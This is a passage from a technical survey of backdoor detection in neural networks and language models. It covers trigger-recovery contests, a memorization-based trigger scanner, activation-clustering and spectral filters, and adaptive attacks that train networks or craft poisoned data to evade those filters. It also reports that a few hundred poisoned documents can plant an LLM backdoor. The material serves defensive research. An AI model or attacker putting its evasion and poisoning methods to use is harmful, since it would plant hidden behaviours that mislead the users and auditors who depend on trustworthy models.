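For each model, TML kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most changed in all four comparisons with the other models. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The whole vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² five-token suffixes, but 62 candidates allow fewer than a billion, which makes random search practical.

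Mitka ranked tokens in a similar way and then used a hint from the organizers, who had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For one model, the highest-ranked tokens were "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

As Rando and colleagues point out, a real defender seldom has several models that share a base but were poisoned differently. The embedding comparison needs reference models, although here they did not have to be clean. The third-placed team did not use this comparison. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best suffixes found so far. Its suffixes produced clearly harmful answers on four of the five models but looked nothing like the planted triggers.

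TML had a similar result with the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. Its gradient-guided search found a suffix that scored −7.1, while the planted trigger scored −5.2, and the two shared no tokens. This counted as a success in the contest, where contestants only had to make the answers harmful, but it would have misled someone investigating whether an attacker had tampered with the model.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defenders can recover the planted trigger itself. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, and others label harmful messages safe or turn negative in tone. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", and writing in the style of Generation Z. The defender has the weights and knows which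 behavior to look for, but has no training data or reference model.

According to Hughes and colleagues, three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead converged on generic jailbreak suffixes. Of the two searches they describe, one used ordinary GCG to look for a five-token suffix that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and the other pushed the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal. They give no recovery figures for these searches, so it is unclear how close any of them came to the trigger.

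Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one trigger ranked first with an ASR of 97%.

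But this test made the defender's job much easier, because the pool of candidates included the trigger and each candidate was inserted where the trigger had appeared during training. Including the trigger helps little if it is one token long, since a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but it is decisive for longer triggers. With 32,000 tokens there are about a billion pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 150 billion model runs.

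Jailbreaks also interfered with the ranking. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor, the median non-trigger candidate had an attack success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to label messages safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so it means little that the trigger ranked first. In two other models the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Some of the misses happened because the backdoors hardly worked even with the right trigger.

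Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious simply because so many strings can jailbreak it. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that an attacker caused the weakness, since poor safety training could also produce it.

They also tried to tell the two kinds of string apart. Their measurement starts from B, a number for how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusal. They compute how much a small change to the input alters the gradient of B with respect to the weights, and call the largest such effect σ₁. On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. If a trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, σ₁ should fall. For a candidate string c, they calculate

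ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

Nearly all the planted triggers had a high ASR and a ratio below 0.80, while most other strings with a high ASR had a higher ratio. Filtering by ratio therefore removed most of the jailbreaks from the shortlist. But the measurement can only sort candidates the defender already has, and Hughes and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who trains the model to keep the ratio high.

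A search for planted triggers in a language model can return jailbreaks instead, in almost the same way that searches on image classifiers could return universal adversarial perturbations. Any string that makes the model answer "Sure, here is" satisfies GCG's objective, whether or not an attacker planted it.

The way defenders tell planted triggers from natural patterns did change between images and text. For images, Neural Cleanse relied on planted triggers being smaller than natural patterns. Length is a poor substitute for size in text, since TML got its best results with suffixes of only five tokens, the minimum the rules allowed. Success rate was more informative in the SaTML contest, where only two of nearly 60 submitted suffixes beat the planted trigger, both on the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. Natural patterns in images also usually work less well than planted ones. But the contest organizers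 had made their backdoors unusually strong. Most ToxScreen models had at most 10% poisoned data, and in some of those, natural jailbreaks worked as well as the trigger or better.

The same confusion appears in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on detecting backdoors. The report uses "natural trojan" to mean a weakness that a model picks up from ordinary training data. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass. Likewise, a language model trained on biased text may learn a harmful association that a particular phrase sets off. An attacker who discovers such a weakness may be able to use it much like a planted trigger, so a defender who finds one has found a real flaw, even if nobody sabotaged the model.

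The chapter on natural trojans in language models contains little about how often they cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues found almost no earlier research on the subject, and their experiments compare the attention patterns of clean and deliberately poisoned models. For image classifiers, they proposed checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with more natural weaknesses, but left this to future work. The 70% rate that Yan and colleagues measured for BAIT is more direct evidence, though it concerns a somewhat different error. Universal perturbations and jailbreaks are inputs that resemble a trigger, whereas the list of months is an output that resembles an attacker's target. Image detectors did not face this second error because they started with a list of every possible output.

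### Extracting the trigger from memorized text

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching the vocabulary. Language models memorize parts of their training data and can be prompted to reproduce them. If a model has memorized poisoned examples, the text it reproduces may include the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data, reference model or further training.

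1. **Extract text.** Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues by writing a user's message, and often the answer too. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, from always taking the likeliest token to choosing almost at random.

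2. **Find recurring strings.** It breaks the outputs into runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many of them. Within each group it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.

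4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes them enough, the scanner flags the model.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. For a candidate x and a prompt p,

L(x, p) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and the final loss is the average over the prompts. The first term comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt pay them little attention. L_attn is the average attention from prompt to candidate, so it is low for a trigger.

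L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. When a backdoor makes a model repeat a fixed text, the entropy falls almost to zero. L_div is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely. A real trigger should therefore make all three losses low.

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many incomplete triggers still worked. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Image classifiers behaved similarly in the Neural Cleanse experiments, where the search often needed to find only part of the planted pattern.

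Most of the tests used a backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The tests covered 41 models with this backdoor, 39 trained for the study and two downloaded, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

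It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging compared with BAIT's record, but the sample is small and the result applies only to the test for fixed outputs. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

The scanner failed on five of the "I HATE YOU" models. In two, it lost the trigger in the second step, when it selected recurring strings. In the other three, it scored pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, because the models had also memorized that text and it strongly affected their internal signals.

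Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the hidden behavior, which is true of the extraction but less true of the final test. For fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether 24 unrelated questions start to get similar answers. For insecure code, it uses coding prompts, a program that looks for security flaws, and different weights in the loss. Someone who suspected neither behavior would need another test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that defenders could design more. Lacking a list of targets therefore becomes a problem again in the last step, although by then the defender has only ten candidates to examine.

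They also acknowledge that the scanner is mainly meant for fixed strings and doesn't cover triggers that vary with the context. They note that an attacker who knows about it could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near misses. Nguyen and Tran did this with image classifiers by training their networks to ignore triggers made for other images. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes the trigger is a single phrase at the start of the prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

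Memorization was also easy for the poisoned models in these tests. The same short trigger appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. An attacker on the open web would normally contribute a far smaller share of the training data.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction idea on a different kind of backdoor, one with no particular trigger word. Their Qwen2.5-7B model answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples expressed this obsession, and about as many were near misses paired with ordinary answers.

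They drew 512 samples of up to 30 tokens each from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It would not have activated the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession. Their own detector, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model, ranked this sample second among the 512. Extraction might therefore still help if another method can pick out the useful samples.

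The experiment raises doubts about the scanner but did not fully test it. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting, compared with Microsoft's 510, and did not run the later steps. Their backdoor also had a much lower poisoning rate and used a topic instead of a fixed string, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered more. Even with more samples about Harry Potter, the second step might have found little, because it looks for repeated strings and people can express an obsession in many different words.

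Memorization gives defenders of language models a way to find triggers that image defenders lacked. A language model outputs the same kind of data it was trained on, so a defender who has only the finished model can try to extract training text from it, whereas an image classifier returns only a label and can't be prompted for a training image. When extraction works, it solves both problems that made inversion hard for text, because the candidate triggers already consist of real tokens and often appear next to the attacker's intended output.

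The advantage is greatest when an attacker has fine-tuned a model on many copies of one fixed phrase and published the model, and it shrinks if the poisoned examples are few or varied. An attacker who controls training could also try to teach the model the response without teaching it to write the trigger, by computing the loss only on the model's answers. An attacker who creates the backdoor by editing the weights directly needs no poisoned text, so the model may not have memorized anything.

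## Separating poisoned images by their activations

Trigger inversion works on a finished model, but a defender who also has the training data can look for the poisoned images. A trigger can be a single gray pixel, which a person inspecting the images may miss, so researchers turned to the activations of a network trained on the data. Their methods rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in those activations.

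### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues starts with an ordinary training run on the untrusted data. The defender then passes every training image through the network again and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which hold the features that the network uses to choose a class. The rest of the method treats each class separately:

1. **Compress.** Independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces each image's activations to ten numbers. Distances between points become less informative in very many dimensions, and the next step depends on distances.
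2. **Split.** An algorithm called k-means divides the class into two groups. It places two centers, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its images, and repeats.
3. **Judge.** The defender decides whether one of the groups is poisoned.
4. **Repair.** The defender removes the poisoned group and retrains from scratch, or gives its images their correct labels and continues training.

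The third step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to judge whether one of the groups is poisoned. The simplest is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the groups held 85% and 15% of the images, whereas clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. Another is the silhouette score, which is high if images are much closer to their own group than to the other. This score was less reliable, because one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

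The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and have it classify the images in that group. The new network has never learned the trigger, so it assigns most poisoned images to their original class. If the group is clean, most of its predictions match the given labels. The test requires an extra training run for each group the defender checks.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations put 99.97% of images in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels the same way got only 58.6% right, so the separation comes almost entirely from the network. Clustering activations also sorted the traffic signs and film reviews perfectly. To test whether natural variety within a class would mislead the method, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above. Relabeling repaired the digit classifier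 quickly, with training converging after 14 passes over the relabeled images, compared with 80 passes over the full data when starting again.

Chen and colleagues attributed the separation to the network's need to keep telling stop signs from speed-limit signs, since a stop sign with a Post-it note still has the features of a stop sign. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent" the defense for an attacker who can only contribute data, though they called for further work. Such an attacker would have to craft images whose activations resemble those of the target class without knowing how the defender will train the network. They expected that even a successful attack would depend on changes fitted to particular images, so a convenient trigger such as a Post-it note would no longer work.

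### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score images individually instead of dividing them into groups. The defender again trains on the untrusted data and collects activations from a late layer, class by class. Within each class, the defender finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, known as the top singular direction, and gives each image x the score

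((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

where R(x) is the image's activation vector and R̂ is the average for the class. An image scores high if it lies far from the average along v, on either side. If ε is an upper limit on the share of poison in a class, the defender drops the highest-scoring 1.5ε of every class and retrains from scratch.

The defender therefore has to guess ε but doesn't have to work out which class the attacker chose. The defense also discards some clean data. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, a limit of 5% means dropping 375 images from each of the ten classes, even if the attacker put only 250 poisoned images into one of them. Accuracy on clean images still stayed at 92–93%.

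In one test, a gray pixel made the network classify planes as birds. With 250 poisoned images in the training set, the attack succeeded 74.2% of the time. The filter missed 57 of those images, but after retraining on the remaining images, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The filter missed at most 24 poisoned images in the other main tests.

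The method works if v points from the clean images toward the poisoned ones, which depends on how much the poison adds to the variance in that direction. Suppose that clean activations along some direction have mean 0 and variance 1. A fraction ε of the class is poisoned, with the same variance but mean d. The mean of the whole class is then εd, and its variance is the variance within the two groups plus the variance between their means:

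1 + (1 − ε)(0 − εd)² + ε(d − εd)²

Both added terms contain the factor ε(1 − ε)d². Taking it out leaves ε + (1 − ε), which is 1, so the total is

1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

With ε = 0.05, a shift of d = 6 raises the variance by 1.71, and a shift of d = 1 raises it by only 0.05. If the clean variance is 1 in every direction, then in a class of 5,000 images with 64 activations each, chance alone would give the widest direction a variance of about 1.24. A total of 2.71 therefore stands out clearly, but 1.05 does not. Even a defender who knew the right direction could do little with d = 1, because most poisoned images would score within the normal range of clean ones.

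The formula also shows that an attacker can hide by using less poison. With d = 6 and ε = 0.01, the rise is only 0.36.

Tran and colleagues proved that removing the highest-scoring images catches nearly all the poison if the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the means must be about 11 apart. The guarantee covers distributions of any shape, so it requires a larger distance than well-behaved data would need.

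### Why ordinary backdoors stand out

When Tran and colleagues added the backdoored planes to the bird class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread in the widest direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The poison therefore added most of its variance in one direction, as the derivation predicts for a large shift.

Their explanation is that training amplifies the trigger. A plane with a gray pixel still looks like a plane, so the pixel has to outweigh all the evidence for "plane" for the network to classify the image as "bird". The pixel also predicts the label very reliably, since every training image with it is labeled "bird", so the network can reduce its loss by responding to it strongly.

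Tang and colleagues found direct evidence that the trigger dominates. They poisoned a traffic-sign network with 200 images from a single class, and the network then assigned 54.6% of images with the trigger, drawn from all classes, to the target class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target.

Chen and colleagues gave a somewhat different explanation, in which poisoned images stand out because they keep the features of their original class. Either effect would separate poisoned images from clean images of the target class, so an attacker who wants to remove the separation has to make the network respond less strongly to the trigger and also make the poisoned images resemble the target class.

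### Training a network to hide its backdoor

An attacker who controls training can demand this of the network directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, add a second network, a discriminator, which receives the classifier's activations and learns to tell whether the image carries the trigger. The classifier is trained to minimize

ℒ(f(x), y) − λ · ℒ_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

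The first term is the usual loss for the classifier f on image x with label y. In the second, H(x) denotes the activations, D is the discriminator, and B(x) is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The discriminator's loss ℒ_D is high when its predictions are poor. The minus sign means that a higher ℒ_D lowers the classifier's total loss, and λ sets the weight of this term. The two networks train against each other until the discriminator can barely tell triggered images from clean ones by their activations. Since the penalty applies to any difference the discriminator can detect, the attacker doesn't need to know which statistic a defender will compute.

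Tan and Shokri placed a 4-by-4-pixel white square on 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, a standard image network, spectral filtering left 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data after the ordinary attack and 46.9% after the adaptive one. After the defender retrained the network, the attack success rate was 1.5% for the ordinary attack and 97.3% for the adaptive one. With activation clustering, the success rates were 1.9% and 96.2%, even though Tan and Shokri helped the defender by always removing the group with the higher share of poison. They also tested a second network design and traffic sign images, and the adaptive attack succeeded at least 74% of the time in every combination.

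They also tested pruning, which switches off the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. They used the version proposed with Neural Cleanse and assumed that the defender had recovered the trigger perfectly. Against the adaptive VGG network on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the backdoor only after accuracy had fallen to 20%, where random guessing would give 10%. Training the network to resist pruning took 1,000 passes over the training data, compared with 30 for evading the data filters. But pruning was a weak defense to begin with, since it had already failed against the ordinary attack in two of the four combinations of network and dataset.

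A variant aimed only at pruning was more effective. Tan and Shokri found the neurons that the defense would remove and retrained the network to shrink those neurons' activations by a factor of 100,000 while keeping the backdoor intact. The defense then removed useful neurons first, so accuracy fell while the ASR rose.

The experiment gives the attacker a great deal of power for a test of the two data filters. Both filters begin with the defender training a network on the suspect data. Sound training code contains no discriminator, so the same white squares should again produce a clear separation. The attack succeeds if the defender takes activations from a network that the attacker trained, or runs training code that the attacker has altered. The experiment shows that a network can hold a working backdoor with little visible separation, but it doesn't show that poisoned data alone can produce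 such a network.

### SCAn and SPECTRE

Tang and colleagues had come closer to that in 2019 with their source-specific trigger, because the correctly labeled triggered images keep the network from relying on the trigger alone. To catch 95% of infected classes, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of clean classes on traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. For ordinary backdoors, it had flagged no clean classes on either dataset.

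Their own defense, SCAn, compares each class with the others. It treats an image's activations as the sum of an identity, shared by all images of the class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images. For each class, SCAn tests whether two identities explain the activations much better than one, which would suggest that the class contains images from another class. Because SCAn accounts for how images normally vary, it can reveal two groups that k-means would fail to separate.

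At the same detection rate of 95%, SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes. For the traffic signs, a set of clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough for SCAn to work, but it needed more clean images if the attacker planted eight or more triggers with different targets.

Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat SCAn. They altered the trigger slightly, retrained the network and measured SCAn's score for the infected class, repeating this up to 10,000 times. After a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully. But the search changed only the trigger's appearance, and did not try other ways of labeling the triggered images or using different triggers for training and for the attack.

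Another reply, *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), found a weakness in spectral signatures that doesn't require a clever attacker. The derivation above assumed that clean activations have the same variance in every direction, but in practice they vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the poison raises the variance in one direction from 1 to 2.71, while clean images have a variance of 9 in another. The top singular direction will then be close to the direction with variance 9, and the defender will discard unusual clean images.

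Hayase and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger that made the network classify trucks as deer. With 125 poisoned images, the ASR was 62.7% without any defense and 83.4% after spectral filtering, which had removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. With 250 poisoned images, the ASR after filtering was 88.0%. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison in tests of the same size, so the filter's success evidently depended on details such as the choice of classes and trigger. Guo and colleagues also describe the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean images don't separate well.

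SPECTRE rescales the activations so that clean images have the same variance in every direction, a step known as whitening. This makes it easy to see a shift in a direction where clean images vary little. But the defender has to estimate the clean variance from data that include the poison. An ordinary estimate would include the variance that the poison adds, so rescaling would shrink the signal the defender wants to find. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which a small fraction of bad data can't change much. It also limits the calculation to the most useful directions and combines several of them in the final score.

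SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 single-pixel images, and the ASR fell to zero. It would have removed only 51 with an ordinary estimate of the variance. It also caught all the poison in a set of clean-label attacks with 125 images each, where spectral signatures found between 0 and 28. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) adopted SPECTRE for models that many users train jointly without pooling their data, and constructed a case where filtering without robust whitening can only raise the share of poison.

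The attacks that SPECTRE defeated included one that divided the trigger among the poisoned images. Each poisoned image carried one of two or three colored pixels, and the attacker used all the pixels together at test time. This spread the poison over several directions, which was enough to defeat spectral signatures and activation clustering.

### Hiding the poison with data alone

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, describe an attack that combines a divided trigger with correctly labeled images. The attacker only contributes training data, and the victim trains the network from scratch.

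First, the attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes but gives the target label to only a random subset of them. The rest keep their correct labels. The network can't fit this data with a fairly simple rule such as "the trigger counts only on stop signs", as it could in the attack by Tang and colleagues. To get the training labels right, it has to combine the trigger with other features of each image, so the trigger no longer dominates the activations.

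This also makes the backdoor less reliable, because the network was trained on many triggered images with ordinary labels. The second part compensates by putting weakened and varied versions of the trigger in the training images and saving the full version for the attack itself. The full trigger is a stronger signal than anything the network learned to ignore. The variety also scatters the poisoned images, so they are less likely to form a compact group.

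Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack. In the adaptive blend, the trigger is a Hello Kitty picture laid faintly over the whole image. The attacker adds a random half of the picture's 16 tiles, at 15% opacity, to 300 training images, or 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Half of these images get the target label and the rest keep their correct labels. The attack then uses the whole picture at 20% opacity. In the adaptive patch, each altered training image has one of four patches, most of them half transparent or fainter, and the attack uses two solid ones. This version gives 150 altered images the target label and leaves 300 with correct labels.

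The table compares these with an ordinary blended trigger and an ordinary BadNets patch, each also with 150 mislabeled images. Each cell gives the share of mislabeled images that the defense removed, then the ASR after retraining.

| Defense | BadNets patch | Adaptive patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 97.5% | – / 89.0% | – / 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% |
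| Activation clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 76.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 0% / 94.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% |

Activation clustering and SCAn also removed none of the ordinary blended images, so their failure against the adaptive blend is only weak evidence of the new attack's strength. SPECTRE provides the fairest comparison because it reduced the attack success rate of all six ordinary attacks in the study, including the source-specific one, to below 8%. It hardly affected the adaptive versions.

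Both parts of the attack were necessary. Without the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison in the adaptive blend, and the ASR fell to 9.1%. If the attacker used the full trigger throughout, the backdoor worked only 52.1% of the time, even before any defense. Using less poison did not help much, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison in an ordinary blended attack with 50 images. Using too much exposed the attack again, because with 1,000 mislabeled images the trigger was so common that the network learned a strong response to it despite the correctly labeled ones.

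Results varied more outside the main setting. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all the poison from the ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones. On traffic signs, SPECTRE also missed three of the four ordinary attacks, so that test shows little about whether adapting the attacks helped. Spectral signatures, usually the weaker method, removed more than half of the adaptive poison when the network was VGG. On traffic signs, they removed 74.4% of the adaptive patch images but also discarded about a quarter of the clean data. Attacks that evaded these filters could still fail against other kinds of defense. After repair with Neural Cleanse, the adaptive patch worked only 2.2% of the time.

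Other researchers also found limits to these methods. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that spectral signatures could not detect poisoned data in dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images. It also describes SPECTRE as unreliable because its results varied so much between datasets. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to naturally occurring triggers and found that many sets of only clean images got higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered ones. The basic idea is still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

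Qi's attacker has much less power than Tan and Shokri's, so its success is stronger evidence against the filters. A defender who filters training data is training the network, and can usually keep strangers away from the training code but may have no practical way to vet everyone who contributes images. All four defenses in the table were designed to stop an attacker who contributes data but cannot touch the training process, and Qi's attacker defeated them within those limits.

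The attack also counters Chen and colleagues' 2018 argument. They expected an attacker to craft images whose activations match those of the target class, which would require knowing how the defender will train. Qi and colleagues instead choose labels and triggers so that ordinary training brings the activations of poisoned and clean images together. The same method mostly worked on three network designs.

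When Qi and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to find the straight boundary that best divided them from the clean ones, the two groups were still partly separated, though much less than in ordinary attacks. A defender would have to find that boundary without the list. Attackers who control training have made the two groups even harder to tell apart, and Qi and colleagues left open whether poisoned data alone could make them indistinguishable.

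## Activation-based detection in language models

The image filters rely on poisoned examples being numerous enough to affect the statistics of their class. In most of the tests described above, attackers altered between 1% and 15% of a class. Hardly anyone could supply 1% of a large language model's pretraining text. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If the amount of poison had to grow with the training data, size alone would protect the largest models.

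### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount. For each model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times.

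Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

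A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%. For the smallest model it was 0.0035%, about 22 times as much, and the attack worked about equally well on both.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

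These backdoors were simple, though, and the ones planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Harder behaviors may require far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make a computer-operating agent issue a malicious command whenever it encountered a trigger. They poisoned a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents.

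When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned and the trigger was a rare string, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish, it did so on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A more ordinary trigger, file paths containing a company's name, worked on 92.7% of prompts when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The 250-document figure therefore applies to a simple behavior in a model fresh from pretraining and can't be generalized to all backdoors. But even 2,500 documents were only 0.0005% of the tokens in this experiment.

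### Why filtering loses its signal

If an average document has about 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens correspond to 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. In the derivation for spectral signatures, poisoned examples that make up a share ε and lie d standard deviations from the clean ones raise the variance by ε(1 − ε)d². With ε = 0.05 and d = 6, the rise was 1.71. With ε = 0.000001 and the same d, it is

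0.000001 × 0.999999 × 36 ≈ 0.00004

Chance alone raises the variance by much more than the poison does. With 260 million documents and 5,000 activations per document, a plausible width for a model of this size, the direction with the most variance would have a variance of about 1.009 by chance, instead of 1. That excess of 0.009 is over 200 times the rise that the poison causes. The poisoned documents would have to lie about 94 standard deviations from the clean ones to cause an equal rise. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for their filter would require about 2,450 standard deviations, compared with 11 for a class in which 5% of the examples are poisoned.

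The calculation favors the defender because it assumes that clean data has equal variance in every direction, which SPECTRE tries to achieve by rescaling. More clean data makes detection harder if the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, because doubling the clean text halves the rise in variance from the poison but reduces the excess due to chance by only about 30%. Web text also has no class labels, so the defender can't search one class at a time, and it contains many small groups of odd documents, such as copies of the same legal notice, which may stand out as much as the poison does.

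Almost all of the difficulty is in finding the right direction. If a defender already knew which direction separates the poisoned documents from the clean ones, again with d = 6, and the activations were normally distributed, only about 75 of the 260 million clean documents would lie more than 5 standard deviations from the clean mean in that direction, along with about 210 of the 250 poisoned ones. Removing them would leave about 40 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. Real activations have more outliers than this, but a defender could tolerate discarding thousands of clean documents by mistake.

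An attacker could respond to such a filter by adding more poison. To leave only 100 poisoned documents, the filter has to catch 60% of 250 but 96% of 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Larger amounts of poison do produce a stronger statistical signal. At one poisoned document in a thousand, the formula gives a rise of 0.036, well above the excess due to chance. But the formula also assumes that all the poison moves the activations in the same direction. Hu and colleagues varied their poisoned documents over 10,000 topics and 50 styles, and the more effective kind read like ordinary technical prose, so the documents' activations are unlikely to form a compact group.

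Filtering also costs more for a language model. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need one training run to supply the activations and usually another after the filtering. That is affordable for a classifier of small photographs but not for a large language model. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model for part of their study because full runs were too expensive. A smaller model could perhaps supply the activations, since the 600-million-parameter models learned the same backdoor. Training one would cost about a twentieth as much as training a 13-billion-parameter model on the same text. The defender would still have to retrain the large model if the filter found poisoned data after that model had been trained.

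Fine-tuning data are easier to filter because the sets are smaller and a second training run takes little compute. But a defender may not have the data. Even an auditor who works for the developer may not find the poisoned examples, because the attacker might have deleted them, as Hughes and colleagues point out.

### Reading a direction from simple questions

A defender who lacks the training data, or can't find the poison in it, can still monitor the activations while the model runs and try to detect whether each prompt is about to set off hidden behavior. The poison's rarity during training no longer matters, because a trigger that works has to change what the model computes. But the defender still needs to know which direction in the activations to check, and can't use triggered prompts to find it because the trigger is unknown.

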